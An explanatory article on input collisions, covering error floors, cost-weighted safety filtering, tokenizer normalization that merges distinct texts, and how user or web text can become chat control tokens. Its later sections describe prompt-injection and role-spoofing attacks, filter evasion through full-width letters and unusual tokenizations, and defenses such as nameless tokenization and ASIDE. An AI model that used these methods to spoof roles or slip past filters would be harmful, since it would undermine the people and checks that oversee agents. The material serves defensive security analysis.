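When researchers know the exact distribution of inputs, the error of trained networks comes very close to the calculated minimum. In one of Wang and colleagues' tests, the inputs are points in a square and the network ignores horizontal position. At a fraction c of heights, all points at the same height share a label. At the other heights, the most common label covers a fraction m of the width. The minimum error is therefore (1 − c)(1 − m), and the measured error was within 3 percentage points of it across 30 combinations of c and m. In a regression test, the error averaged 1.002 times the minimum for an invariant network and 1.001 times for an equivariant network.

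A robot test mixed stacking blocks, where mirroring is correct, with sorting them to fixed sides, where it is incorrect. If a fraction c of the tasks is stacking, a mirror-equivariant network can succeed at most 0.5 + 0.5c of the time, and the measured success rate stayed close to this limit. In the duck experiment, the researchers also reversed the label whenever the yellow duck stood to the left of the orange one, which is a difference in position that a rotation-invariant network can't detect. The reversal leaves two of the eight possible turns, 0° and 180°, unchanged. For the other six, the network can be right only half the time, so its maximum accuracy is 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.5 = 62.5%. The trained network's accuracy matched this figure.

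All these tasks were designed for the purpose, and Wang and colleagues say the main limitation of their bounds is that they require knowing the input distribution. With real data, an engineer can instead group a dataset by representation and count the labels in each group. Zopf (2022), in *1-WL Expressiveness Is (Almost) All You Need*, did this for 11 collections of graphs, using color refinement to form the groups. In MUTAG, a set of 188 molecules, one round of refinement gave only 32% of the distinct graphs a unique representation. The accuracy ceiling was still 95.7%, because most of the graphs that shared a representation also shared a label.

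In another collection, IMDB-M, the highest possible accuracy was only 63.3%, although refinement separated every pair of graphs that really differed. No architecture could do better, because the collection contains many identical graphs with different labels. An engineer should therefore calculate the least possible error for both the original inputs and the merged representations, and attribute only the difference to the collision.

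Counting also tends to underestimate the floor. If a collision class contains equal numbers of two labels, its true error rate is at least 50%, but a dataset with only one member of that class shows no conflict.

### When one mistake costs more than the other

The formula above gives every mistake the same weight. Suppose a safety filter receives 10,000 requests from one collision class, of which 1% are dangerous. If the filter allows them all, it misses 100 dangerous requests, an error rate of 1%. If it blocks them all, it raises 9,900 false alarms, an error rate of 99%. Allowing everything is therefore the better policy under the formula.

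Let a false alarm cost 1 and a missed harm cost β, and let p be the dangerous share of the class. Per request, allowing costs βp on average and blocking costs 1 − p. Blocking is at least as good when

p ≥ 1/(1 + β).

*When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026) uses the same threshold for decisions about donated kidneys. For the filter, the two policies break even at β = 99 when p = 0.01. If a missed harm is more than 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the filter should block the whole class, even though 99 out of 100 requests in it are harmless. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, likewise argues that a bank can be right to refuse a large card payment that is probably legitimate.

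A filter can also send requests to a person for review. *Ranking Is Not Deciding* (2026), which concerns planted documents in systems that retrieve text for language models, includes this as a third choice with its own penalty. The table uses a review penalty half as large as the penalty for a false alarm, and it assumes that reviewers make no mistakes.

| Policy for the 10,000 requests | Missed harms | False alarms | Total cost if β = 10 | Total cost if β = 1,000 |
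|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow all | 100 | 0 | 1,000 | 100,000 |
| Block all | 0 | 9,900 | 9,900 | 9,900 |
| Block half at random | 50 | 4,950 | 5,450 | 54,950 |
| Send all to a person | 0 | 0 | 5,000 | 5,000 |

Blocking at random always falls between the first two policies, with 99 false alarms for each missed harm it prevents. Changing the threshold can't improve on this, because every request in the class gets the same score and so falls on the same side. For the same reason, a rule that refers uncertain cases to a person will refer either all 10,000 requests or none. Reviewers also have to see the original requests. If their screen shows the normalized text, they can't tell the requests apart any better than the filter can, and their review costs more.

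Referral doesn't make the model better at the task. In *Cost-Aware Abstention for LLM-Based IT Ticket Classification* (2026), a fixed break-even rule referred every ticket in seven of the tests with prompted language models, which prevented routing errors only because the models no longer routed any tickets.

A model's stated confidence has the same limitation. In *On Uncertainty Calibration for Equivariant Functions*, Berman, Ginesin and colleagues (2025) extend the error bounds to calibration, the agreement between a model's confidence and how often it is right. They found that calibration suffers when the model's symmetry doesn't match the data. Even a perfectly calibrated model still can't tell colliding inputs apart. A filter that rates every request in the class "99% likely to be safe" is calibrated for the class as a whole, even though it is badly wrong about the 100 unsafe requests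 in it.

### Rare inputs and attackers

Suppose one merged input in a million needs special treatment. The lowest possible average error is 0.000001, but a model achieves it only by mishandling the rare input every time. To handle the rare input correctly in 10% of cases, it must fail on at least 10% of the ordinary ones. A random sample of 10,000 inputs has only a 1% chance of containing the rare one, so testing is unlikely to reveal the problem. A safety specification therefore needs the worst-case figure as well as the average.

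The figure of one in a million describes ordinary users, but an attacker who knows about the collision can send the rare input every time, which makes the average almost irrelevant. Attackers also change the calculation for the filter. If they raise the dangerous share of the class from 1% to 10%, the break-even value of β falls from 99 to 9. If they send nearly all the traffic, blocking is the better policy for almost any β.

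Answering at random reduces the worst-case probability of failure to one half, but this is weak protection against someone who can try again. If each attempt independently succeeds half the time, the probability that at least one of ten attempts succeeds is 99.9%.

Attackers can also create collisions by altering inputs until they coincide. In *Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss*, Dai, Ding and colleagues (2023) calculate the best possible accuracy against such an attacker. They group inputs with different labels whenever the attacker could turn all of them into the same input. Within each group, the probabilities of classifying each input correctly add up to at most 1, and a linear program finds the highest overall accuracy that these limits allow.

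For three equally likely inputs, the best accuracy is one half if the attacker can make any two of them coincide but not all three, and one third if all three can coincide. (The paper presents its formulas for these cases as losses, but its linear program shows that they are accuracies.) An attacker has an easier task when the model has built-in collisions, because the altered inputs only have to fall into the same collision class rather than be identical.

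## Text that normalization and tokenization merge

The easiest collisions to find in a language model are those in its tokenizer. Anyone can run the tokenizer on a laptop and check whether two texts produce the same list of numbers. Training the model doesn't change the tokenizer, so it can't remove these collisions.

Take the text "Set laser to  5 MW ☃", with two spaces before the 5, and a tokenizer of an older type that ignores capital letters:

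1. Normalization turns the capitals into small letters and the two spaces into one, which gives "set laser to 5 mw ☃".
2. Splitting cuts the text at spaces and punctuation into "set", "laser", "to", "5", "mw" and "☃".
3. Lookup matches each piece against the vocabulary, a fixed list that usually has between 30,000 and 260,000 entries. If "laser" isn't on the list, the tokenizer breaks it into smaller entries, such as "las" and "er". No entry matches the snowman, so it becomes the unknown token.
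4. Numbering replaces each entry with its position on the list. The model receives only these numbers.

Numbering gives each entry a different number, but each of the earlier steps can merge texts. Normalization turns both "mW" (milliwatt) and "MW" (megawatt) into "mw", although a megawatt is a billion times larger. Lookup would have given any other missing symbol the same token as the snowman. Splitting loses information if the program discards the spaces where it cuts. Altıntaş and colleagues show a harmless case in which mBERT's tokenizer gives a formula for cubic metres the same tokens with or without spaces inside its braces.

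### Pairs whose difference matters

Each of the common many-to-one rules merges some texts that need different answers:

| Rule | One text | Another text | What the difference means |
|---|---|---|---|
| NFKC, superscripts | 2³ + 1 | 23 + 1 | The answers are 9 and 24 |
| NFKC, full-width letters | "ａｄｍｉｎ" == "admin" | "admin" == "admin" | In the programming language Python, the first comparison is false and the second is true |
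| Lowercasing | a 5 mW laser | a 5 MW laser | The first is a laser pointer, and the second is a billion times as powerful |
| Accent stripping | Un policier tué | Un policier tue | In French, the officer is dead in the first and kills someone in the second |
| Whitespace collapsing | A second command indented under "if test_mode:" | The same command without the indent | In Python, the first runs only in test mode and the second always runs |
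| Unknown token | Service today: 👍 | Service today: 👎 | One is praise and the other a complaint, if the vocabulary lacks both symbols |

The surrounding words often resolve the ambiguity. A model that receives "5 mw laser pointer" can safely interpret "mw" as milliwatts, because nobody sells a 5-megawatt laser pointer.

The unknown token can make a very large set of inputs indistinguishable, because the tokenizer maps every character missing from its vocabulary to that one token. Google's language model T5 has no token for curly braces, and Altıntaş and colleagues note that this makes it a poor fit for many programming languages.

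Other tokenizers delete what they can't represent. *TokEval* (Meister, 2026) describes three that did so by accident. They work on bytes, the units in which computers store text, and a byte can have 256 values. The training program made entries only for the values that occurred in a sample of English, so 32 were missing, including the one for the opening curly brace. The tokenizers silently dropped the missing bytes, so `print("{")` and `print("")` reach the model as the same text.

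The fault improved the test results. Meister measures how well a model predicts code in bits per byte, where lower is better. A model with one of the faulty tokenizers scored 0.371, and the same design with a tokenizer that covered all 256 bytes scored 0.399. The test files contained carriage returns, an old line-ending character that was absent from the training code. The faulty tokenizer deleted them, so its model never had to predict them. Choosing between the two tokenizers by this score would have meant choosing the faulty one.

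### When an encoder merges nothing

Gastaldi and colleagues treat a tokenizer as an encoder τ, which maps texts to token sequences, and a decoder κ, which maps token sequences to texts. They call the tokenizer exact if κ(τ(x)) = x for every text x. The encoder of an exact tokenizer is injective, because if τ(x) = τ(x′), then x = κ(τ(x)) = κ(τ(x′)) = x′.

This argument holds only if the decoder works from the tokens alone. Some older translation systems kept a copy of each unknown word and put it back into the finished text, so their output could look complete even though the network had received only the unknown token.

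An encoder that merges texts also limits what a model can learn to write. Suppose that 30% of the texts in some collection are "10⁵" and 70% are "105". After NFKC normalization, every training example is "105", so even a perfect model of the tokens will always write "105" and never the exponent. Gastaldi and colleagues prove the general rule. Let p be the true distribution of texts, and suppose that with more and more training the model's distribution over token sequences approaches the true one. The decoded texts then approach p if and only if

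κτp = p,

that is, if encoding and decoding together leave the distribution as it was. In the example they change it from 30% and 70% to 0% and 100%, and more data of the same kind would not change that.

### Encode, decode, compare

One test of exactness, based on its definition, is to encode a text, decode the result and compare it with the original. A match and a mismatch are both easy to misread.

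A text can pass a round-trip test (encode, decode, compare) and still collide with another. With NFKC normalization, both "105" and "10⁵" come back as "105". The decoder returns the same text for every member of a collision class, so at most one member can pass, normally the plainest. Running the test on ordinary prose will therefore miss most collisions.

A text can also come back changed from encoding and decoding when the tokenizer merges nothing, because the decoder can alter it. Suppose the decoder deletes spaces before full stops. "Stop ." then comes back as "Stop.", even though the two have different tokens and the model can tell them apart. Gastaldi and colleagues mention the extreme case of a tokenizer that swaps two texts, returning each in place of the other. Neither text comes back as itself, but the encoder must have given them different tokens, or the decoder could not have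 returned two different texts.

A failed round trip is therefore only a lead. The full procedure is as follows:

1. Encode a text x and decode the result to get a text y. Keep x short enough that the software doesn't cut it.
2. If y differs from x, encode y too. If x and y have the same tokens, they collide.
3. If their tokens differ, look for the unknown token among those of x. If it is there, x collides with any text that has another missing character in the same place. If it isn't, suspect the decoder.
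4. Generate variants of x from the Unicode Consortium's tables, which list each character's plain equivalents, its capital and small forms, and its breakdown into letter and accent. Add variants with extra spaces, tabs, line breaks and invisible characters.
5. Encode every variant and store it under its token sequence. Variants stored under the same sequence belong to one collision class.
6. Set aside the groups in which a single response would suit every member.

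Step 5 is much faster than comparing texts pair by pair. Unicode has roughly 160,000 assigned characters, which make almost 13 billion pairs, but a program has to encode each character only once. It should put each character between two letters, because many tokenizers trim spaces from the ends of a text, and a space on its own would seem to vanish.

Timor, Mamou and colleagues (2025) ran the first half of step 1 and the comparison on five tokenizers in *Accelerating LLM Inference with Lossless Speculative Decoding Algorithms for Heterogeneous Vocabularies*. In their method, a small model drafts text for a large one to accept or reject. The two models may have different tokenizers, so the software must decode and re-encode the draft. When a tokenizer changed the text in the process, the large model accepted noticeably fewer of the drafted tokens.

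The team took the first 100 characters of randomly chosen news articles. Four tokenizers, including those of GPT-2 and Qwen2, returned the excerpts unchanged, but the tokenizer of a small model, vicuna-68m, did not. The team's results table lists the four as injective, but the test can't establish that because news articles seldom contain superscripts or full-width letters. One of the four came from the SentencePiece library, and if it used the library's default, NFKC, it passed only because the excerpts contained nothing that NFKC changes.

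The failure of vicuna-68m is equally hard to interpret, because the team doesn't give its cause. Tokenizers in this family usually add a control token at the start of a text. If the decoder printed that token, every excerpt would fail even though the encoder had merged nothing. Encoding the returned text again, as in step 2, would help to show whether the encoder had merged anything.

Meister's software automates the comparison and reports the share of texts that come back unchanged and the character error rate, which is the number of single-character corrections needed to restore the original, divided by the original's length. If many texts change but the error rate is near zero, Meister takes this as a sign of minor, systematic changes such as normalization. For safety work, a low rate doesn't show that the changes are harmless. Turning "10⁵" into "105" in a laboratory report of 1,000 characters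 gives an error rate of 0.001, but it makes the bacterial count wrong by a factor of almost a thousand.

Users are unlikely to notice any of this. Timor and colleagues point out that generation software normally returns the original prompt followed by the new text, so a person who typed "10⁵" still sees "10⁵" on the screen.

### Which tokenizers merge what

Sorted by their rules, the 14 tokenizers that Altıntaş and colleagues compared fall into six groups:

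| Tokenizer | Unicode normalization | Runs of spaces and line breaks | Characters missing from the vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGLM | NFKC | Become one space | Split into bytes |
| mBERT | None | Become one space | Become the unknown token |
| Qwen-3, Aya | NFC | Kept | Split into bytes |
| TokenMonster | NFD | Kept | Ignored |
| ByT5 | None | Kept | None, since it reads only bytes |
| GPT-2, GPT-4o, Llama-3.2, Gemma-2, Phi-3, Tekken, BLOOM, Comma | None | Kept | Split into bytes |

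NFC and NFD are the milder Unicode normalization forms. An "é" can be a single character or an "e" followed by a separate accent. NFC converts both to the single character, and NFD converts both to the pair. The two versions look identical on screen, so merging them rarely matters, except perhaps to a programmer investigating why two file names don't match.

Newer models may follow other rules. For a model with downloadable weights, the rules are usually in a file called tokenizer.json. Its "normalizer" entry lists any rules for rewriting text, and the "unk_token" and "byte_fallback" entries determine what happens to characters missing from the vocabulary. Even if the "normalizer" entry is empty, the application may rewrite the text before it calls the tokenizer.

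Companies that keep their tokenizers private often still report how many tokens a text uses. Meister used such counts to work out approximate splitting rules for Anthropic's Claude models. The counts can also rule out a collision, because two texts with different counts must have different tokens, but matching counts don't show that the tokens are the same.

NFKC has a clear benefit. Altıntaş and colleagues trained 14 language models that differ only in their tokenizers, then tested them on simple questions rewritten in full-width, superscript, circled and other decorative characters. The model with XGLM's tokenizer, which applies NFKC, lost 9% of its accuracy, while the others lost between 58% and 67%. The rewriting didn't change what the questions meant, so the experiment measures the benefit of merging texts with the same meaning, but not the harm of merging texts with different meanings,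 such as 2³ and 23.

### Writing words as they sound

A more radical kind of normalization replaces spelling with pronunciation. In *Phonemes to the Rescue*, Miletić, Kallini and Shutova (2026) convert text into the International Phonetic Alphabet, which has about 200 symbols, before tokenizing it. They aim to treat languages more equally. Ordinary tokenizers often need more tokens for the same content in languages with little training data or a non-Latin script, which makes a model slower and more expensive to use in those languages.

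The team trained 32 pairs of tokenizers, one of each pair on ordinary text and the other on phonetic text, and tested them on 24 languages. Across ten kinds of measurement, such as compression and equality between languages, the phonetic tokenizer was clearly better than its partner in 158 comparisons and clearly worse in 118.

The conversion merges homophones, which are words that sound the same. "Rain" and "reign" have the same transcription, so "How long did the rain last?" and "How long did the reign last?" become the same question. A model can infer which word was meant if the writer adds that the queen died young, but not from the question alone.

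Miletić and colleagues report that language models trained on phonetic text did not lose accuracy on two standard benchmarks. In one of these, PAWS-X, the model judges whether two sentences mean the same thing, and many of the pairs contain the same words in a different order. Merging two homophones would seldom change the answer, so the result is weak evidence that the mergers are harmless.

An engineer can estimate the errors this merging causes by grouping the words in a pronouncing dictionary by transcription and looking up how often each word occurs. For a task that depends on the exact word, the minimum error rate on isolated words is the combined frequency of all but the most common word in each group. The minimum is lower for sentences, because the other words usually make the meaning clear.

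### One text, several token sequences

Tokenizers also have the opposite fault, in which one text corresponds to several token sequences. Timor and colleagues found 14 ways to build "hello" from the vocabulary of Qwen2-7B, including "hell" plus "o" and "hel" plus "lo". A word of m letters can be split in at most 2^(m−1) ways, because each gap between letters is either cut or not, so the maximum for "hello" is 16. Across 150,000 vocabulary entries, the average number of ways was 144 and the highest was 65,536.

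Most encoders always choose the same split for the same text, so a person who types "hello" can't choose a different one. The other splits arise when a model writes. It picks one token at a time, and as Gastaldi and colleagues explain, the usual final step of a neural network can't give any token a probability of exactly zero. The model may therefore write "hel" and then "lo". If the software decodes this answer and encodes it again for the next turn of a conversation, the model receives a different token sequence from the one it wrote.

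A model may therefore respond differently to two versions of the same text, whereas a collision forces it to respond identically to different texts. Geh and colleagues (2025), cited by Altıntaş and colleagues, found that splitting a request into tokens in an unusual way can preserve its meaning while getting it past a model's safety training and two filters, LlamaGuard and ShieldGemma. An attacker must be able to submit tokens instead of text, which anyone running an open-weight model can do.

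Having several possible splits also makes it harder to calculate how likely a model is to write a given text, because the calculation has to add the probabilities of all the splits. If the model gives "hello" a probability of 0.5 as a single token and 0.1 in pieces, the word's probability is 0.6, but a program that checks only the standard split will report 0.5. Long texts have so many splits that calculating the exact sum takes a lot of computation.

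Because the different sequences remain distinct inside the model, training can teach it to treat them alike. One method splits the training text into tokens at random, so that the same word appears in many forms. Another leaves the model unchanged and converts its token probabilities into probabilities for single bytes. Altıntaş and colleagues tried this second method on their model with the Gemma-2 tokenizer. The average loss of accuracy on altered questions fell from 26% to 17%, but accuracy on the unaltered questions also fell, from 86% to 65%. These figures imply that accuracy on altered questions fell from roughly 64% to 54%, so the model became more consistent mainly because it answered fewer unaltered questions correctly. With the conversion, forty questions took several hours instead of a few minutes.

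### Cures and what they cost

The most thorough fix is to drop normalization and let the model read bytes. Every text then has its own sequence, provided that all 256 byte values are in the vocabulary. In the training data of Altıntaş and colleagues, 100 billion tokens covered about 100 gigabytes of text with ByT5's byte-level tokenizer and 471 gigabytes with Gemma-2's. A byte-level model therefore has to process almost five times as many tokens for the same text, and a standard transformer needs about 22 times as much computation to compare every token with every other. The model also has to learn which differences don't matter. The model trained with ByT5's tokenizer lost 58% of its accuracy on questions in decorative characters, about as much as most of the other models.

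Most of the tokenizers in the table above use ordinary entries for common text and bytes for everything else. This keeps rare characters distinct and lengthens only the passages that contain them. An engineer still has to check the normalizer, because Qwen-3's tokenizer works this way but first applies NFC, which can merge different character sequences.

Removing NFC appears to do little harm. Meister trained four pairs of tokenizers, identical except that one in each pair applied NFC. In three pairs, the resulting models differed by at most 0.0004 bits per byte on ordinary text, less than the 0.001 change that typically comes from retraining the same model from a different random start. The fourth pair differed by more.

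A third option is to rewrite the text in a way that preserves the difference. For capitals, the tokenizer can lowercase a word and put a marker in front of it. "CO", the formula for carbon monoxide, becomes a marker for "all capitals" plus "co", and "Co", the symbol for cobalt, becomes a marker for "first letter capital" plus "co". The model can then apply what it has learned about a word to all its capitalized forms, but each capitalized word takes an extra token.

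NFD does nearly the same for accents. It turns "tué" (killed) into "tue" (kills) plus an accent, so the two words remain distinct. TokenMonster is the only one of the 14 tokenizers that applies NFD. It had the smallest loss of accuracy when Altıntaş and colleagues varied accents in languages other than English, 33% compared with an average of 44%. TokenMonster differs from the rest in many other ways, so NFD may not be the reason.

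A similar fix is possible for superscripts. A normalizer could rewrite "10⁵" as "10^5". This would merge it with text that has the same meaning and that some people already type.

Systems with a safety filter should also give the filter and the model the same normalized text. Suppose the model's tokenizer applies NFKC and the filter's does not. An attacker can write a forbidden request in full-width letters, which the filter may fail to recognize but NFKC will convert to ordinary letters for the model. Running the normalizer once, before the filter, prevents this.

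If a filter lowercases its input and the model doesn't, the filter must treat "5 mW" and "5 MW" the same way, even though the model can answer them differently. A filter should therefore merge two texts only if the model also merges them.

A filter that shares the model's normalizer can't tell apart any texts that the normalizer merges. Somebody also has to update the filter and repeat the tests whenever the supplier changes the model's tokenizer. If the system also passes the user's original text to a tool, such as a program that runs code, the filter has to check that text too, because differences that the normalizer removed may affect what the tool does.

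## User text that turns into control tokens

Besides pieces of ordinary text, a tokenizer's vocabulary contains control tokens. Chat systems need them because a language model doesn't receive a conversation as separate messages. It receives one long list of numbers, which the software builds with a chat template, a set of formatting rules supplied with the model:

1. The software puts the messages in order: the system message with the developer's instructions, the user's messages, the model's earlier replies, and the results of tools such as a web search.
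2. It adds a control token for "start of message" and the sender's role, such as "user" or "tool", before each message, and a control token for "end of message" after it.
3. The tokenizer turns everything into numbers. Each control token has a reserved number.

Only the control tokens mark where one message ends and the next begins. Each has a written name, which the template contains as text and the tokenizer converts to the token's reserved number. If the tokenizer also converts names that appear inside a message, two different conversations can produce the same token sequence.

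Suppose an assistant reads a shop's web page for a customer. In one conversation, the page gives the opening hours, and the customer then writes "Cancel my order." In the other, the customer writes nothing more, and the page contains the opening hours followed by the written names of the border tokens and the words "Cancel my order." If the tokenizer converts those names into the actual border tokens, both conversations become the same sequence.

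The assistant should cancel the order in the first conversation but not in the second. No model that reads only the token sequence can do both, whatever its weights or safety training, because the sequence is the same in each conversation. Asking the user for confirmation would be appropriate in both, provided that text from a web page can't pass as the user's answer.

Willison (2024), in *SQL injection-like attack on LLMs with special tokens*, passed on a warning from the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy that user text can turn into control tokens. Karpathy compared this to SQL injection, in which a website pastes a visitor's text into a database command and the database runs part of that text as a command.

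### An audit of 256 tokenizers

Yang and colleagues began their audit with the 400 most downloaded text-generation models on a public hub. They left out 120 that had no chat template and 24 whose tokenizers would load only by running the publisher's own code. For each of the remaining 256, they built sample conversations, noted which reserved numbers the template added, and checked whether text in a user message could produce any of them. It could in every tokenizer, and in 255 it could also do so through the function that serving software normally uses to apply the template.

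The usual advice is to turn on split_special_tokens, a setting that breaks the names of control tokens into ordinary pieces. With it on, 145 of the 256 tokenizers (56.6%) still produced control tokens from user text. The setting affects only tokens that the publisher has registered as "special", and 56.2% of the models have at least one control token without that label. These are most often the markers around tool calls, tool results and the model's reasoning, which matter most in agents.

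With the setting on, 85% of the 59 Qwen tokenizers and 72% of the 18 from DeepSeek still turned user text into control tokens, but none of the 16 from Meta, Google and OpenAI did.

The audit tested only tokenizers, and a company can protect its running service in the software around the tokenizer. Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2026) say in *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* that the control tokens of modern chat templates can never appear inside a message. The audit shows that, for downloaded models, this is true only if the person running the model prevents user text from turning into control tokens.

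It is also hard to check afterwards whether user text became control tokens. *Same Bytes, Different Authority* (2026) points out that the tokenizer call determines whether a string becomes reserved or ordinary tokens, but the string looks the same in every log. Engineers should therefore log the token IDs as well as the text, and test every route by which text enters the prompt, including tool results and retrieved documents.

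### An encoder that cannot produce control tokens

Yang and colleagues propose a repair called nameless tokenization. A standard tokenizer looks for the names of control tokens in a table before it splits the rest of the text. The repair separates the two jobs:

1. Copy the tokenizer and empty that table. The copy handles ordinary text as before but has no way to turn text into a control token.
2. Fill in the chat template with placeholders instead of messages. Any control token's name in the result must then come from the template.
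3. Replace those names directly with their reserved numbers.
4. Encode everything else, including the messages, with the copy.

If C is the set of control tokens and E is the copy's encoder, then E(t) contains no member of C for any text t. This holds without a list of dangerous strings, because the copy has no rule that maps text to a control token. The two conversations about the order now have different token sequences, because only the template can insert the tokens that mark message borders. Different texts inside a message can still produce the same tokens if the copy keeps a normalizer such as NFKC.

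The researchers also tried 16,415 altered spellings of control tokens' names. Of these, 27.3% produced a control token without a defence, 5.1% with the usual setting on, and none with nameless tokenization.

A simpler defence is to filter the names out of messages, but this creates new collisions. If a filter deletes them, a developer who asks what a particular marker does sends the same question whichever marker it was. To measure this damage, the team wrote 200 test items about blocks of text that contained control tokens' names. The model had to copy the block, give the first marker, count the markers or replace them. The table shows averages over five open-weight models:

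| Treatment of control tokens' names in messages | Accuracy on ordinary tasks | Accuracy on text containing the names |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89.1% | 8.5% |
| Delete them | 89.1% | 2.2% |
| Replace them with a placeholder | 89.0% | 23.0% |
| Replace their characters with lookalikes | 88.6% | 24.1% |
| Nameless tokenization | 88.9% | 59.9% |

Without a defence, the models did badly partly because copying a control token's name meant producing the token that ends the reply. With nameless tokenization, they copied 74% of the blocks correctly but counted the markers correctly in only 43%. Nameless tokenization can't have caused the small difference on ordinary tasks, because it left the token sequences of those prompts unchanged. The team attributes the difference to one model whose output varies slightly between runs.

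### Text that only resembles a border

Nameless tokenization gives the two conversations different sequences, but the model may still respond to them the same way. Yang and colleagues put the same instruction in text the five models had to process and varied what came before it. The models followed the instruction 62.4% of the time with nothing before it, 92.8% after an imitation border made of ordinary text, and 99.9% after a border made of real control tokens. The imitation border therefore added 30.4 percentage points, and using real control tokens added only another 7.1. With a differently worded instruction, the real tokens had no advantage over the imitation.

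The repair made more difference when the system message also told the model to treat the user's text as data. With that instruction, the repair reduced the success rate of attacks using a forged border from 98.3% to 50.0% on Llama-3.1-8B and from 99.0% to 23.3% on Ministral-3-8B. For forged tool results, the rate fell from 53.4% to 0.7% on Qwen3.8-27B. But in tests without the instruction, the success rate of forged system messages rose from 46.9% to 68.0% after the repair. The forged messages remained in the user's message as ordinary text, and the models tended to obey them.

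Commercial models have the same weakness. Edelman and colleagues placed imitation user messages in tool results, where the text could not become real control tokens. In a test with harmless office and household tasks, every model except Gemini 3.1 Pro carried out the planted task more than 95% of the time, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so 72.5% of the time. The planted text could contain any characters, so a tool that escapes some of them may offer more protection.

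These failures are learned, because the token sequences differ. In ordinary training data, a message's style, visible formatting and control tokens all indicate the same sender, so a model can learn to rely on any of them. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) found that models' internal representations of who is speaking follow the style of the text more than its official label. Training can correct this, but the correction carries over poorly from one misleading cue to another. When Edelman and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-27B to resist imitation borders, it became no better at resisting misleading style. Training against misleading style helped only slightly with imitation borders.

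They had more success with detection. They trained a simple classifier to identify the sender of a piece of text from the model's internal values, then compared its output with the serving software's record of who sent the text. If the classifier reads part of a tool result as coming from the user, the software flags it. The classifier separated attacks from clean conversations almost perfectly, although they had trained it on conversations made of random tokens. It detects only impersonation, so it can miss a planted instruction that the model doesn't mistake for the user's.

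### The claim that instructions and data are inseparable

Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, make a much broader claim. They argue that no standard language model can ever be perfectly safe from prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in material it should only process. By "safe" they mean that decisions such as refusing a request or calling a tool depend on what untrusted text means and not on how it is written. Their argument runs as follows:

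1. A token has the same embedding, the vector that represents it at the model's input, in an instruction as in data.
2. Suppose a classifier has to tell from the model's internal values whether text is trusted. If the values for trusted and untrusted text overlap, it must sometimes be wrong.
3. Attention, the operation by which a transformer combines tokens, mixes untrusted text into the values that determine the model's decisions.
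4. People can write the same meaning in endlessly many ways, and training covers only finitely many of them.
5. Therefore, no mechanism inside the model can guarantee that its decisions depend only on meaning.

Step 1 is certain, because Pant and colleagues found that 62% to 82% of the different tokens in a collection of system prompts also occurred in users' messages. But the word "cancel" looks the same in a customer's request and in a novel, and readers tell the two apart by context. Step 2 therefore matters only if the overlap persists after the model has taken context into account, as Pant and colleagues assume it does.

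Whether they are right depends on whether text outside the template can produce control tokens. With a default tokenizer it can, so the customer's message and the web page can produce the same sequence, and the overlap is certain. If only the template can write control tokens, the sequence up to any token shows who sent that token. Nikolaou and colleagues proved that different sequences almost surely lead to different internal states, which implies that trusted and untrusted tokens never share a state in this case, so the classifier's lowest possible error is zero in exact arithmetic.

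Edelman and colleagues show how a model could use this information by constructing a two-layer transformer in which each token has a single embedding, whoever sent it. The first layer marks each token that comes right after a real start marker, and the second finds the latest marked "user" or "tool". They prove that this network identifies the sender correctly in every conversation up to a chosen length, regardless of the messages' text, provided that no message can contain a real control token. Shared embeddings alone therefore don't make the two sources impossible to tell apart.

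They chose the weights by hand and don't show that training would find them. One weight in the construction sets how much an imitation of a start marker counts. In conversations without imitations, every value of that weight gives the same output, so training on them can't teach the network to ignore imitations.

Pant and colleagues support their assumption with measurements on Llama 3.1 8B, using a statistic that grows as two sets of internal values move apart. For system prompts and user messages, it rose from 0.61 at the input to 0.91 at layer 8, then fell to 0.76 by layer 31. They take this as evidence of substantial overlap, but the statistic can be well below its maximum even when two sets share no values. The system prompts and user messages also differ in subject and style, so the result is weak evidence about the sender's role.

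Step 4 concerns over-sensitivity, as in adversarial examples, rather than collisions. Two wordings of one request enter the model as different sequences, and a model could respond to them differently even if it always correctly identified the sender of each message.

The proof's final step is also invalid. Training on some wordings doesn't guarantee correct behaviour on the rest, but it doesn't follow, as the proof concludes, that the behaviour fails on one of them. A thousand correct test sums don't guarantee that a calculator will get the next one right, but it may still get them all right. The argument does support the weaker conclusion that training examples alone can't prove a model safe.

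### Separate embeddings for instructions and data

Pant and colleagues exempt systems that enforce a separation by design, and they name ASIDE as an early example. In this method, which Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025) introduced in *ASIDE*, the software labels each piece of text as instruction or data, and the model rotates the embedding of every data token by a right angle:

(x₁, x₂, x₃, x₄, …) becomes (−x₂, x₁, −x₄, x₃, …).

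The rotation changes every nonzero vector, so a word in an email never has the same embedding as that word in an instruction. Nothing written in the email can change its label. A control token forged inside the email would also be rotated, so its embedding would differ from that of a real control token.

The team fine-tuned six models in this way without showing them any attacks. Planted instructions succeeded on average 4.9% of the time on one benchmark, compared with 14.7% after ordinary fine-tuning, and 28.1% of the time on another, compared with 45.6%. When the researchers gave the planted instructions unrotated embeddings, one of the models followed them almost twice as often, which is good evidence that the rotation caused the improvement. Still, the 28.1% success rate shows that a model can follow a planted instruction even when the text is correctly labeled.

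An earlier method adds a learned vector to each token's embedding to mark it as system message, user message, data or output. *Instructional Segment Embedding* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports average robustness gains of up to 15.75% and 18.68% on two benchmarks. Zverev and colleagues found that it gave almost no benefit against planted instructions in their tests. In a model using this method, a simple classifier could separate instructions from data perfectly at the input, but in later layers it did little better than in an ordinary model.

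It is unclear how much ASIDE reduces a model's performance on ordinary tasks. Its developers, Zverev and colleagues, report little change in the usefulness of the models' answers. Yang and colleagues tested a released ASIDE model and found that almost every attack on it failed, but its accuracy on their three ordinary tasks was 74.7%, compared with 86.1% for the same base model without ASIDE. Zverev and colleagues also studied only single exchanges. Labelling is harder in a long conversation, where a user may want the assistant to follow the instructions in a document.

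### Enforcement outside the model

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) recommends treating the model as untrusted and having a separate program check every action it requests against a security policy. In the shop example, this program could keep the original messages and block any cancellation that the customer didn't ask for. Because the program uses the messages as they were before tokenization, the check works even if the model can't tell the two conversations apart.

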